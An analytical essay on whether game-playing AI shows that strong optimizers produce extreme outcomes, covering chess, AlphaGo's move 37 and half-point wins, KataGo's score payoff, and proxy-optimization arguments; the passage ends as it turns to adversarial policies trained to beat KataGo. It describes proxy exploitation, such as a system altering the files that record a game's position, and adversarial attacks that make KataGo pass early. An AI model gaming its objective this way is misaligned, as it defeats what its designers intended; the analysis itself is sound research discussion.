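# Atypical means and extreme outcomes: what game-playing AI shows about strong optimizers

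## Two things that can be extreme: the action and the result

A strong optimizer is a system that searches well enough to find options scoring far above what people would find for the same goal. The most familiar examples are programs that play board games. Stockfish, the leading chess program, beats any human player, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. People who write about AI risk often use these programs as examples because the programs have long been far better than people at something difficult and their goal is easy to write down.

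These writers argue, in short, that because game programs win with moves no human would play, a stronger system with more power over the world will produce a world no human would want. Quartz's *It's not a human move*, a report from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, moves within a few lines from the grandmasters' bewilderment at AlphaGo's move 37 to the old fear that our machines will destroy us. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to work on superhuman AI, credits Stockfish with "brilliant feints and novelties" and later describes the danger as a system that tries to win "with the game board replaced with the physical universe".

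MIRI's full case includes a separate argument that developers will fail to give such a system the goals they intend, so it does not depend on odd moves. A member of MIRI's staff who worked on the text explained, in an online discussion titled *Chess bots do not have goals*, that chess was there to answer two common objections: that machines will never beat people at thinking tasks, and that they will never hold to one aim over a long stretch. Chess answers both, but it gives much less support to the short argument, which moves from a claim about an action ("no human would play this") to a claim about a result ("no human would want this").

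### Actions, states and payoffs

An action is something a system does, such as a chess move. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation that may come up, so a chess program's policy fixes its reply to every position. Following a policy leaves the board, or the world, in some state. A payoff function then gives that state a number, for instance 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Two maps stand one behind the other:

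action or policy *a* → state *s* = T(*a*) → payoff u(*s*)

When chance is involved, T gives a distribution over possible states, and the payoff is an average over them. An optimizer looks for the action *a* that makes u(T(*a*)) large.

Some formal work drops the first map. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) treats value as a function from states of the world to numbers. It defines an optimizer as a process that, as its power grows, shifts probability onto the states with the highest value. In its main example, optimizing power *k* multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(*k* × value), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The paper also describes a railway junction with two switches, which allow four settings. An agent correctly values three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and wrongly gives 1.0 to the fourth, in which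 two trains collide. If all four settings start equally likely, the formula gives the collision a probability of 31 percent at *k* = 1, 70 percent at *k* = 10 and 99 percent at *k* = 50. The calculation leaves out the action that sets the switches, which is routine work for a signalman.

Means are atypical when people doing the same task would be very unlikely to choose them. For a chess move, the natural test is how often strong players would make it in that position. The answer depends on the comparison group, and atypical moves can be good or bad, since strong players also rarely make terrible ones. It also matters whether the test covers single actions or a whole policy. Watering a lawn on any one day is not unusual, but hardly anybody would do it every day through a wet winter.

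An outcome is extreme when the resulting state is far outside what people doing the task produce or intend, whatever actions led to it. How far outside it is depends on what we measure. Nearly every long chess game ends in a position nobody has seen before, but nobody calls the result extreme, because the features that matter (who won, and by what rules) are the usual ones. A cure for a disease that doctors have never managed to cure would be new, but it wouldn't be extreme in this sense, because a cure is what they intended.

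A high payoff is distinct from both an atypical action and an extreme outcome. It is a high value of u(*s*), and many very different states can share the same value. The optimizer's rule for choosing contains only u and T, with no term for how likely a person would be to act that way or how far the result lies from human results. Strangeness of either kind is therefore a by-product. An action is usually atypical because people cannot see where it leads, which depends on T, while an outcome is extreme because u gives a top score to a strange state.

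Weeding a garden is enough to illustrate all four combinations.

| | Ordinary outcome | Extreme outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical means** | The gardener pulls the weeds by hand and has a tidy garden. | The gardener sprays a common weedkiller, and a storm washes it into the village well. |
| **Atypical means** | The gardener borrows two goats for the weekend and has a tidy garden. | The gardener takes a flamethrower to the weeds and burns down the street. |

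If the payoff counts only the weeds that remain, all four gardeners get the maximum payoff. The goats are the counterexample to the short argument from games, which is that a program in the bottom row will therefore end up on the right. The weedkiller and the railway junction show that the opposite inference also fails, because an agent that does only ordinary things can still cause a disaster.

### Why the top score may lie at an edge

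To get from the bottom row to the right-hand column, the argument needs the further premise that the states with the very highest payoffs tend to be strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, proposed a premise of this kind in *Edge instantiation*, a 2016 entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that, for most goals people might try to write down or teach to a very capable agent, the highest-scoring way to meet the goal tends to be a strange extreme case of it.

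Yudkowsky's main example starts from a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. A system could learn the goal from pictures of smiling people, and the hope was that it would make people happy. He replied that a powerful enough system would fill all the space it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the score rises with the number of smiles, and a very small smiling shape still counts as one, then the plan with the most smiles is also the plan with the smallest. Vague instructions alone would not cause this, because a random pick from everything that counts as a smile might be odd or quite normal, whereas a search for the maximum picks something odd every time. The problem would not show up in a weak system, since the only ways it could find to produce more smiles would be ways of making people happy.

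The definition places this maximum at an edge of "the solution space", a phrase Yudkowsky uses for several different things. At one point the candidates are objects that look like smiley faces, at another they are strategies for producing them, and later he speaks of the whole universe that contains the most paperclips. The ambiguity is harmless for the smiles, because the strategy and the resulting universe are equally bizarre, but it matters for games. In comments on AlphaGo's victories published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky said that people had expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, which AlphaGo did not do. He called this an "unforeseen maximum", his name for the broader class to which edge instantiation belongs. But people had failed to foresee a way of playing, and the state it led to was a won game of Go, which everybody at DeepMind wanted.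 AlphaGo is evidence that the best strategy can lie where people do not look, but it leaves open whether the best-scoring state can too.

The mechanism behind the smiles is more general. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a farmer has ten fields, with *x* of them under wheat and *y* of them wooded, so that *x* + *y* is at most 10 and neither number can be negative. Maximizing *x* gives *x* = 10 and *y* = 0. Removing the trees is not part of the objective, but any plan that leaves a field wooded scores lower than one that plants that field with wheat.

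The example depends on wheat and woodland competing for the same land, and on the score rising with every extra field of wheat. If the woodland stood on land where wheat could not grow, maximizing *x* would leave *y* free to take any value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the general version. In its model, a state of the world is a list of attributes that people value, each with a lowest possible level, and a shared limit on resources means the attributes cannot all keep increasing. A robot receives a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what the designers want. The proxy always rises with the attributes it covers but ignores at least one other. If the optimization settles on a state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest level there. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of an ignored attribute, spend the freed resources on one the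 proxy covers, and score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this need not be a bad result. If the farmer cares only about the total number of fields in use, ten fields of wheat are as good as any mixture. If the farmer's real welfare is *x* times *y*, the best plan is five of each, worth 25, and the same ten fields of wheat are worth nothing. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives a case in which the starting point also matters. Two features, say happiness and beauty, count equally, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leads to 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Someone who started with 3 of each has dropped from 6 to 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each has gone up slightly, from 4. Neth's condition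 for harm is that some ignored feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Whether this condition holds depends on what people value and what they already have, so knowing how well the optimizer searches isn't enough to settle it.

The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's observation, arguing that variables go to extremes only when the system knows its environment perfectly, which no system does. The objection has some force because neither of the two models includes uncertainty. A farmer unsure how much wheat the last field would yield might well leave it alone. But that uncertainty is no reason to spare the first eight fields, so uncertainty seems to moderate the extremes more than it removes them.

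Chess programs fit Russell's description well. If a program's payoff is 1 for a win and does not count the pieces it has left, it will give up its queen when that makes a win more likely. The ignored variable goes to an extreme, but nobody objects because people do not care about pieces for their own sake. Russell's warning applies only when people care about the ignored variable, which is true of very few variables in chess.

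### Moves harder to predict, victories easier

Chess also shows how surprising means can lead to an unsurprising result. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict all its moves, yet they could be confident that it would win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had tried to write a story about a character far more intelligent than any human and found that he could not. As a player gets stronger, an observer becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result. The exception is a game such as tic-tac-toe, which is simple enough for the observer to know the best play already.

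A spectator can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital explains this with an imaginary second player. The spectator assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make, and a program called RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs. But when Deep Blue plays a move that the spectator thought very unlikely, the spectator should conclude that the move is better than it looks and that Deep Blue is closer to winning. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it has probably blundered. An atypical move is therefore informative only if you know how the player chose it. In Deep Blue's case, the move is evidence about the payoff, because it suggests that a win is nearer, but it is not evidence that the game will end in a state that people never wanted.

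Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of its companion web pages, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, repeats the point with Stockfish 17 and extends it to systems acting in the real world: the smarter they are, the easier it is to predict that they will reach their goals. This works for chess because everyone knows the program's goal and because the prediction is so coarse. The spectator foresees a win but has no idea what the final position will be, which hardly matters because all checkmates count equally. Outside chess, two states with the same payoff may differ in everything people care about, as the four gardens did. Someone can therefore confidently forecast that a system will get a high score without knowing anything about what the world will look like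 afterwards.

### The cap and the seal

Chess has two properties that keep its results ordinary, and writers who use it as an example often treat them as one. The first is that its payoff is capped, meaning that there is a highest value and ordinary success already reaches it. An amateur who wins a club game scores 1, the same as Stockfish does for a win. A payoff can have a maximum without being capped in this sense. The margin of victory in Go, counted in points, is limited because the board has 361 points, but ordinary wins come nowhere near that limit.

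If the farm's payoff is capped, so that it rises with each field of wheat up to four and then stops, every plan with four or more fields of wheat gets the top score, and the number of wooded fields can be anything from zero to six. The cap removes the pressure to clear the last tree but doesn't protect the trees. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell's observation, makes the same point about a factory. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15, new inventions 30, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and conquest of the universe 10⁶⁰. A system that maximizes widgets without limit has a reason to choose conquest, while a system with a target of 15 can meet it by running the factory efficiently. The reply also argues that a target is not completely safe when the system is unsure of hitting it, a difficulty best known from the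 thought experiment of a machine that has to fill a cauldron.

A theorem by Cross and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It concerns how many states an agent must value wrongly before its values can be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimization is certain to drive human value to its lowest level. If people regard no state as perfect, one mistake is enough, as at the railway junction. If people regard some states as perfect, the agent has to undervalue all of them and also overvalue a terrible state. In a world of 1,000 states of which 400 are perfect, that takes 401 mistakes. Chess has an enormous number of won positions, which are perfect in this sense.

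The other property is that the game is sealed, meaning no available action affects anything outside it. The idea comes from Yudkowsky's *Logical game*, which describes a universe containing only a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its only laws of physics. Chess between people isn't sealed. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of the other options a player has, such as bribing the opponent, drugging the opponent, or switching the pieces while nobody is looking. A related entry, *Rich domain*, ranks games by how hard it is to rule out possibilities in them. It places real-world tic-tac-toe above sealed Go, since contact with the rest of the world counts for more in this ranking than complexity.

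Whether a game is sealed depends on what the player can do, so the same game can be sealed for one player and open for another. Stockfish can only output a chess move. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything such a program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. In the discussion of chess bots and goals, the MIRI staff member said that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that a person could list them all in advance and check each one. On this view, the safety does not come from a lack of goals, and it would disappear if the same drive to win had more actions to choose from.

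The cap removes the incentive to go further, because the program would gain nothing by it. The seal limits the program's opportunities, so that it can drive only features of the game to an extreme. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Russell described the world as "a larger chess board", but a larger board would still have both limits, and the world has neither unless somebody supplies it. Chess and ordinary Go have both, so their ordinary results cannot show which limit was responsible. Other cases have only one. A video game with no ceiling on its score can have a seal but no cap. An order to fill a cauldron has a capped payoff but no seal, as does a game of chess if the program can also alter the files that record the position.

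## AlphaGo: moves no human would play, and a win by half a point

Go, as AlphaGo played it, is capped and sealed like chess, but unlike chess it has a score that measures how far ahead a player is. AlphaGo's payoff did not depend on this margin, so its games show what happened to a quantity that human players watch closely but the program had no incentive to keep high.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of its 361 intersections at the end wins. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives extra points called komi. In the matches discussed here, the komi was 7.5 points, and the half point made a draw impossible.

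### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can follow every line of play to the end. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind used two neural networks to reduce the search. One selects moves worth examining, and the other evaluates positions without playing them out.

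The first, the policy network, takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the human's move in about 30 million positions from games between highly ranked players on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, it was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. Its output is therefore an estimate of what a strong human would play.

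A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted the copy toward moves that had led to wins. The reward was zero until the last move, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. DeepMind trained the second network, the value network, on 30 million positions from such games to predict the final result. In all of this training, a win by half a point counted the same as a win by fifty. The value network had learned to predict results only for a komi of 7.5, so when DeepMind tested AlphaGo in handicap games, it kept that komi and gave the opponent extra stones.

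During a game, AlphaGo combines these parts in a tree search, a large number of simulated continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and steps forward. At every position on the way it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + 5 × P(*a*) × √N / (1 + n(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average result, between −1 and +1, of the simulations that have gone through move *a*. P(*a*) is the probability the policy network gives *a*. N is the number of simulations that have continued from this position, and n(*a*) is the number that continued with *a*. DeepMind used the constant 5 in October 2015, when AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui.

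When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree built so far, the program evaluates the position there in two ways. The value network predicts the winner, and a much faster and cruder move-picker plays the game out to the end. The program averages the two results and includes that average in the Q of every move along the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move that received the most simulations.

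Unlike a pure optimizer, AlphaGo uses a rule that includes P(*a*), how likely a person would be to make the move, but the influence of this term fades as n(*a*) grows. A move's resemblance to human play determines how soon the program examines it, and the program then chooses what to play from the results of its search. Predicting human moves helped guide the search but was a poor way to choose moves by itself. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the policy network without search had a rating of 1,517, against 2,890 for the complete program on one machine. On that scale, the network alone would win about one game in 2,700. With search but a simpler source of suggestions than the policy network, the program's rating was 2,077.

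DeepMind also tried steering the search with the network that had improved through self-play. Although this network was the stronger player of the two, the program played worse with it. Silver and colleagues suppose this happened because humans choose a variety of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on the one it rated best.

### Move 37

In game 2 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 diagonally next to one of Lee's stones, a line further from the edge than players thought sound. Lee took about 15 minutes to answer it. In its statement after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Google attributed the figure only to "our data", but a policy network trained on human games produces this kind of number.

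The program that played Lee differed slightly from the published version. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it had larger networks, ran on faster hardware, and used a value network trained on games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. The two versions were otherwise mostly alike, so the published rule shows how the program could choose a move with such a low probability.

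If all moves look equally good, Q is the same for each. The program then keeps taking the move with the largest P(*a*)/(1 + n(*a*)), which spreads the simulations in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets its first simulation after about 10,000 others. Suppose that this simulation and the ones after it give the move a value 0.1 above its rivals, which is an extra five percentage points of winning chance, since Q runs from −1 to +1. After 100,000 simulations, the move has received about 84,000 of them, so the program plays it. If the advantage is only 0.01, or half a percentage point, the move has received fewer than thirty by then, and the program plays something more usual. The real AlphaGo also adjusted the network's probabilities before using them and ran many simulations in parallel, so these figures only illustrate the rule.

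Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, worked through the same paper and concluded that the move was not inevitable. The fast move-picker imitates humans, so the high value probably came from the value network, and AlphaGo might not have learned that value if its games against itself had happened to go differently. Bailey also found nothing in the paper to guarantee that the search tries every legal move. The formula gives a weak guarantee, because the bonus for an untried move keeps growing with N, but in a timed game the search may run out of time before trying the move.

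A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable than it sounds. If 200 of the 250 legal moves each had that probability, people would play one of them on 2 percent of turns, or about three times in a game of 150 moves. Most of these would be blunders. Move 37 was unusual because a very strong player chose it for its results after a long search.

Humans can also play very unlikely moves. Lee's 78th move in game 4, which won him that game, had the same estimated chance of 1 in 10,000, according to Google. The arithmetic above suggests one way AlphaGo could have been unprepared for it. A position several moves deep in the tree may receive only a few hundred simulations, too few to reach a reply to which the policy network assigns such a low probability.

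It is also unclear how much move 37 contributed to the win. DeepMind still calls it "pivotal", but one of the comments on game 2 that Google collected on its match page, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, attributed Lee's defeat to mistakes he made in the endgame, when he was short of time. Stronger Go programs have since rated the move as good, but not as the turning point. Either way, Lee resigned, which is an ordinary result in Go.

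### The first game against Ke Jie

On 23 May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo played the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo had White and won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Under the Chinese rules, Ke Jie finished with 184 of the board's 361 points and AlphaGo with 177, but AlphaGo also received a komi of 7.5 points for playing second.

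At the press conference afterwards, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning", VentureBeat reported. He explained the score by saying that AlphaGo takes the path it rates as most certain, whatever the margin. Ke Jie said that one of its moves shocked him because it would never occur in a game between humans, according to New Atlas' *Google's AI beats world's top-ranking Go player*.

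Under Hassabis's rule, AlphaGo would choose a move that wins 99 percent of the time by one point over a move that wins 95 percent of the time by twenty. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the second 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The margin of victory doesn't affect these values. A program that maximized its average margin would choose the second move. If both moves lose by one point whenever they lose, the first gains 0.98 points on average and the second 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 = 18.95.

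AlphaGo's payoff ranks two moves equally if both win 99 percent of the time, so it doesn't prefer small wins, and tiny errors in its estimates would decide between the moves. A lead shrinks because the moves that would gain more points often start a fight, and any fight risks losing the game. A player who is behind has the opposite incentive. For AlphaGo, a reckless attack that wins 10 percent of the time and otherwise loses by fifty points would have a higher expected payoff than quiet play that wins 2 percent of the time and otherwise loses by five.

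In the middle of a game, a large lead gives such a program some protection against its own misjudgments. This protection matters less as the board fills up. Near the end, a strong player can count the remaining points exactly, so a half-point lead is as safe as a fifty-point lead. One objection to Russell's remark about unconstrained variables was that they go to extremes only when a system knows its environment perfectly. A strong player comes close to such knowledge in the last moves of a Go game.

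The half-point margin is poor evidence of how close Ke Jie came to winning. He faced AlphaGo Master, which had already won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. A later paper by Silver and colleagues gives Master a rating of 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. A gap that large implies that the older version would win about one game in 600 against Master.

### Yudkowsky's reading

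Professionals who analyzed AlphaGo's first two games against Lee in March 2016 thought he had been doing well until each game turned late. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, suspected instead that Lee's chances had been falling steadily on boards that looked even to humans, because the humans were judging by points while AlphaGo was playing for the probability of winning. He wrote the article after game 2 and posted it while AlphaGo was winning game 3.

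Yudkowsky called this an unforeseen maximum and also used it to illustrate edge instantiation. He wrote that a strategy found by very strong optimization will often seem "weird" to people, as if it came from the edge of what is possible, and that it may lack features they consider typical of a solution. In Go, the typical feature was a visible lead in points. Human players who are trying to win tend to build such a lead, but the two were only weakly connected at AlphaGo's level, so the lead disappeared from its play.

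He attributed the misleading appearance to the structure of Go and to the way professionals play against someone stronger, holding on to territory while giving away winning chances they cannot see. He did not suggest that AlphaGo was hiding its strength. It had trained by playing itself and probably had no model of human opponents.

After AlphaGo lost game 4, Yudkowsky added two notes. At the top of the article, he warned that the loss at least partly invalidated it, and that it might take several years to learn whether truly superhuman play also produces games that look even. At the end, he wrote that the near-even games might instead be a quirk of the Monte Carlo algorithm, the family of search methods AlphaGo used. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". He proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a machine plays partly above human level but has flaws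 that a person can learn to exploit, and said this stage might be wider than he had assumed.

The rival explanation is serious. Monte Carlo search estimates the chance of winning by averaging over simulated games. When nearly all of these games end in a win whatever the next move is, the estimates for different moves hardly differ, and the program may play slackly. Some programmers countered this with "dynamic komi", which adjusts the komi inside the search so that a program with a comfortable lead no longer wins nearly every simulated game. Silver and colleagues mention that AlphaGo did not use it.

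AlphaGo Master was far stronger than the version that lost a game to Lee, and it too won a game by half a point, so close scores are not limited to a program with bugs. But Master still used Monte Carlo search with simulated playouts, so we can't tell from this win how much of the close score was due to the payoff and how much to the search.

AlphaGo Zero, the successor Silver and colleagues introduced in the same later paper, provides better evidence for the claim about visible leads. It learned without any human games and dropped the simulated playouts, but kept the tree search. After three hours of training, it went greedily after captures, much as a human beginner does. After 70 hours, it played balanced games with several battles at once, one of which ended in a half-point win. The payoff throughout was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program stopped grabbing visible gains as it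 improved, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's account. The half-point margin is not evidence in itself, since a program playing against itself should produce close results.

Yudkowsky's phrase, that the program threw out territory, is too strong for AlphaGo's style as a whole. It seems more accurate to say that AlphaGo dropped the rule of thumb and took points when they helped. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), by Lucas Baker of DeepMind and Fan Hui, the champion AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, discusses one game that fits Yudkowsky's description. The program has little secure territory while its opponent holds three corners, and its strength lies in its stones' influence over the rest of the board. But AlphaGo also invaded corners early, which gains territory and concedes influence, and in a complicated opening known as the Magic Sword it often gave up access to the center in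 return for territory. In another game it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, which according to a proverb leads only to defeat, to gain just four points and a chance to keep White's stones apart.

Some of these moves soon stopped being atypical. By April 2017 at least one professional had tried the early corner invasion in an official game, and Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's best players, had won a tournament game with the Magic Sword variation.

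### An ordinary win, or a sacrificed margin?

Yudkowsky worded his reading as a claim about strategies, and as such it holds up fairly well. It doesn't extend to results, because human players also win by half a point. Lee Chang-ho, for years the world's leading player, won 73 games in 1995, ten of them by half a point, according to Asia Economy's *The Half-Point Matches of Life*. Lee Sedol won 75 games in 2010 and none by that margin, so the frequency depends heavily on the player. In 2005 half a point decided which professional would challenge for the Tengen, one of Japan's seven major titles, according to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2005* (2005).

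Lee Chang-ho is also a partial precedent for AlphaGo's means. Ryu's *Lee Changho's Half-Point Games as the "Divine Calculator"* describes how, once he judged a win to be certain, he avoided complications and kept giving ground, so that his opponents grew hopeful but still lost. Trading points for certainty was therefore a known human habit. But commentators had already recognized Lee Chang-ho's lead when he gave ground, while in AlphaGo's games they saw no lead.

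Yudkowsky also gives a geometrical reason to expect extremes, which is that the best solution to many kinds of problem lies at a corner of the space of possibilities. This is true of the farmer who maximizes wheat. It does not apply to final positions in Go, because every won position gets the same top score, whether the winner leads by half a point or controls the whole board. Only the estimated probability of winning can peak sharply, and it would peak at a move or plan rather than at a final position.

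A defender of the stronger reading can reply that the final score is also part of the result, and that people care about it. Ryu calls a half-point loss a nightmare for players. A sponsor who wanted a convincing demonstration, or a teacher who wanted the score to reflect a pupil's strength, would have reason to be disappointed with AlphaGo. The program gave up points for a slightly better chance of winning, which fits Russell's observation, this time in a working system rather than an imagined farm.

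However, it happened in a very mild form, and the evidence is thin. AlphaGo played 13 formal games in its three matches against human champions, and the players counted the score in only two of them.

| Opponent | Date | Result | Games counted | Winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5–0 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 | 0 | none |
| Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | 1 | 0.5 points |

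AlphaGo had White in both of the counted games. With a komi of 7.5 under Chinese rules, half a point and 2.5 points are normally the two smallest margins by which White can win. But only close games get as far as counting, because players resign when they see no hope. In the other 11 games one side resigned, probably in most cases because it was further behind. A program that drove its margin down to the minimum would rarely give its opponent reason to resign early. These results fit better with a margin that could end up anywhere because it didn't affect the program's objective.

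The payoff also gave AlphaGo a reason to keep the last half point of its lead, because losing it would have meant losing the game. The farmer who maximizes wheat loses every tree, but AlphaGo could give up only the points it didn't need to win, which had no value under the rules both sides had accepted.

AlphaGo's unusual play deprived observers of their usual way of telling who was ahead. Yudkowsky concluded that someone facing a more intelligent adversary may not learn that anything is wrong until the end, though he called AlphaGo an accidental illustration of the point. This is a real drawback of atypical means, whether the final result is strange or ordinary. A better measure did exist in AlphaGo's case, because the program estimated its chance of winning at every move and resigned when the estimate fell below about 10 percent. Spectators were judging by points, which DeepMind had left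 out of the reward, though other programmers have since included them.

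## Go programs that play for more points, and one that wins on a technicality

AlphaGo gave up points because its payoff did not include them. Other programmers have since made points part of the payoff while keeping the board and rules of Go, so their programs help to show how much of AlphaGo's behavior came from its goal. A separate group of researchers kept winning as the only payoff but trained programs to beat one particular opponent. One of these programs learned to win on a technicality that hardly any Go player would accept.

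### The price of a point in KataGo

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, an open-source program that learned by playing itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wu wanted it to be useful for analyzing human games and for playing with a handicap, so he gave it a reason to care about the score. If *x* is the final margin in points, positive for a win and negative for a loss, KataGo's payoff is

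sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, as in AlphaGo. In the second, *b* is the width of the board (19 at full size), *c* sets how much points matter, and *x*₀ is the margin that KataGo's network predicts when the program starts searching for a move. Wu set *c* to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that.

The arctangent rises steeply near zero and then flattens. With *c* at 0.4 and *x*₀ at zero, a lead of 19 points adds 0.20 to the payoff, the next 19 points add 0.08, and the other 323 points on the board add about 0.10 in total. Wu chose this shape so that KataGo would gain points in simple and likely ways without trying for large gains that probably won't happen. A 5 percent chance of gaining 200 points is worth less than one and a half certain points, whereas it would be worth ten if the term were linear.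 The flattening also keeps KataGo from giving too much weight to large but unlikely losses.

If *x*₀ stayed at zero, a program 60 points ahead would gain only about an eleventh as much from one more point as a program in an even game. To avoid this, Wu resets *x*₀ before each search, which moves the steep part of the curve to where the game now stands. The score term always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so KataGo's payoff is bounded, but no lead is so large that another point stops adding to it.

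Any win is still worth more than 0.6 to KataGo and any loss less than −0.6, so it would never choose a certain loss over a certain win. But it will accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to win by more points. AlphaGo would take a 99 percent chance of winning by one point over a 95 percent chance of winning by twenty. If *x*₀ is zero and any loss is by one point, the one-point option is worth 0.99 to KataGo and the twenty-point option 1.10. KataGo would choose the larger win as long as the chance of getting it stayed above about 90 percent.

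KataGo still became extremely strong while playing for points in this way. It beat ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, in 239 of 400 games after using about a fiftieth as much training computation. Wu did not test how much the score term helped or hurt. Learning slowed by a factor of 1.65 when he stopped training the network to predict the score and the owner of each point, but the program can make such predictions without playing for points.

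### Programs that aim at a large margin

The SAI programs go further. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trained them on a board of 9 by 9 lines, and gave them a network that estimates how the chance of winning would change if the player received *x* bonus points:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

Here *α* is the expected lead, including komi, and *β* measures how confident the estimate is. If *α* is 10 and *β* is 0.5, the chance of winning is 99.3 percent, and a move that gains two more points raises it only to 99.8 percent. If the program subtracts ten points from its own score before evaluating moves, the position looks even, and the same move raises the estimate from 50 to 73 percent.

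SAI has two settings that control how much of its lead it disregards in this way. At zero, it plays only to win, while at the maximum it treats every position as balanced and tries to take every point it can.

When SAI played for points against a much weaker program, which still played better than a strong amateur, its average winning margin with White rose from 7.5 points to about 31, and it won almost as often as before. Against equally strong opponents, its winning margin with White rose from about 10 points to 18 at one of the high settings, but its win rate fell quickly. Morandin and colleagues had expected this because a program that disregards its lead takes unnecessary risks, and a program that is behind but treats the game as even overrates its chances. Most of the drop in win rate disappeared when SAI waited to play for points until its estimated chance of winning had passed 70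 percent.

*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a program on the final margin alone, again on the small board. The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. A strong amateur on the team beat it in 14 games out of 15, although it had held a clear advantage in several of them. It rarely gave up a few stones for a better result elsewhere, and in balanced positions where it could have settled for a narrow win, it kept attacking for more points until it lost. A program that maximizes its average margin is right to risk a small lead when the odds are good enough, but these attacks were mostly bad bets, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the payoff and how much from weak play.

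As expected, programs that played for points won by more when they won. But these were still ordinary kinds of wins, since even losing every stone is a defeat that beginners know well. No program can win by more than the whole board plus komi, which comes to 368.5 points at full size and 88.5 on the small board with the usual komi. The opponent also limits the margin by competing for every point, and SAI's margins grew most when the opponent was weak. Without the cap on its payoff, a Go program has a reason to pile up points, but as long as the game is sealed, it can do so only on the board.

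### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, returned to a payoff that counts only wins and losses. They trained programs, here called attackers, solely to beat KataGo. The attackers beat KataGo almost every time but lost to human amateurs. Beating the strongest available program is normally good evidence of playing Go well, but in this case it was a poor proxy.

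An attacker could only place stones or pass, but during training it could also see the output of KataGo's network for any position, though not the network's weights. Wang and colleagues started with a small, random network, which played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. A program like AlphaGo normally uses its own network to simulate the opponent's replies during tree search, which makes sense when it is training against itself. The attacker's search used KataGo's network for those replies instead, so it could find moves that were bad in general but that KataGo would answer badly. It ran 600 simulations per move.

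An attacker that starts out playing at random learns little from losing every game to a superhuman opponent. The researchers therefore trained the attackers against early versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as the attackers started to win. In the later part of one training run, the researchers also let KataGo search more and more deeply.

This process produced two attacks. The first gets KataGo to pass too early. The researchers then modified KataGo to block that attack and trained a new attacker, which won by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. The table gives the results against the unmodified KataGo.
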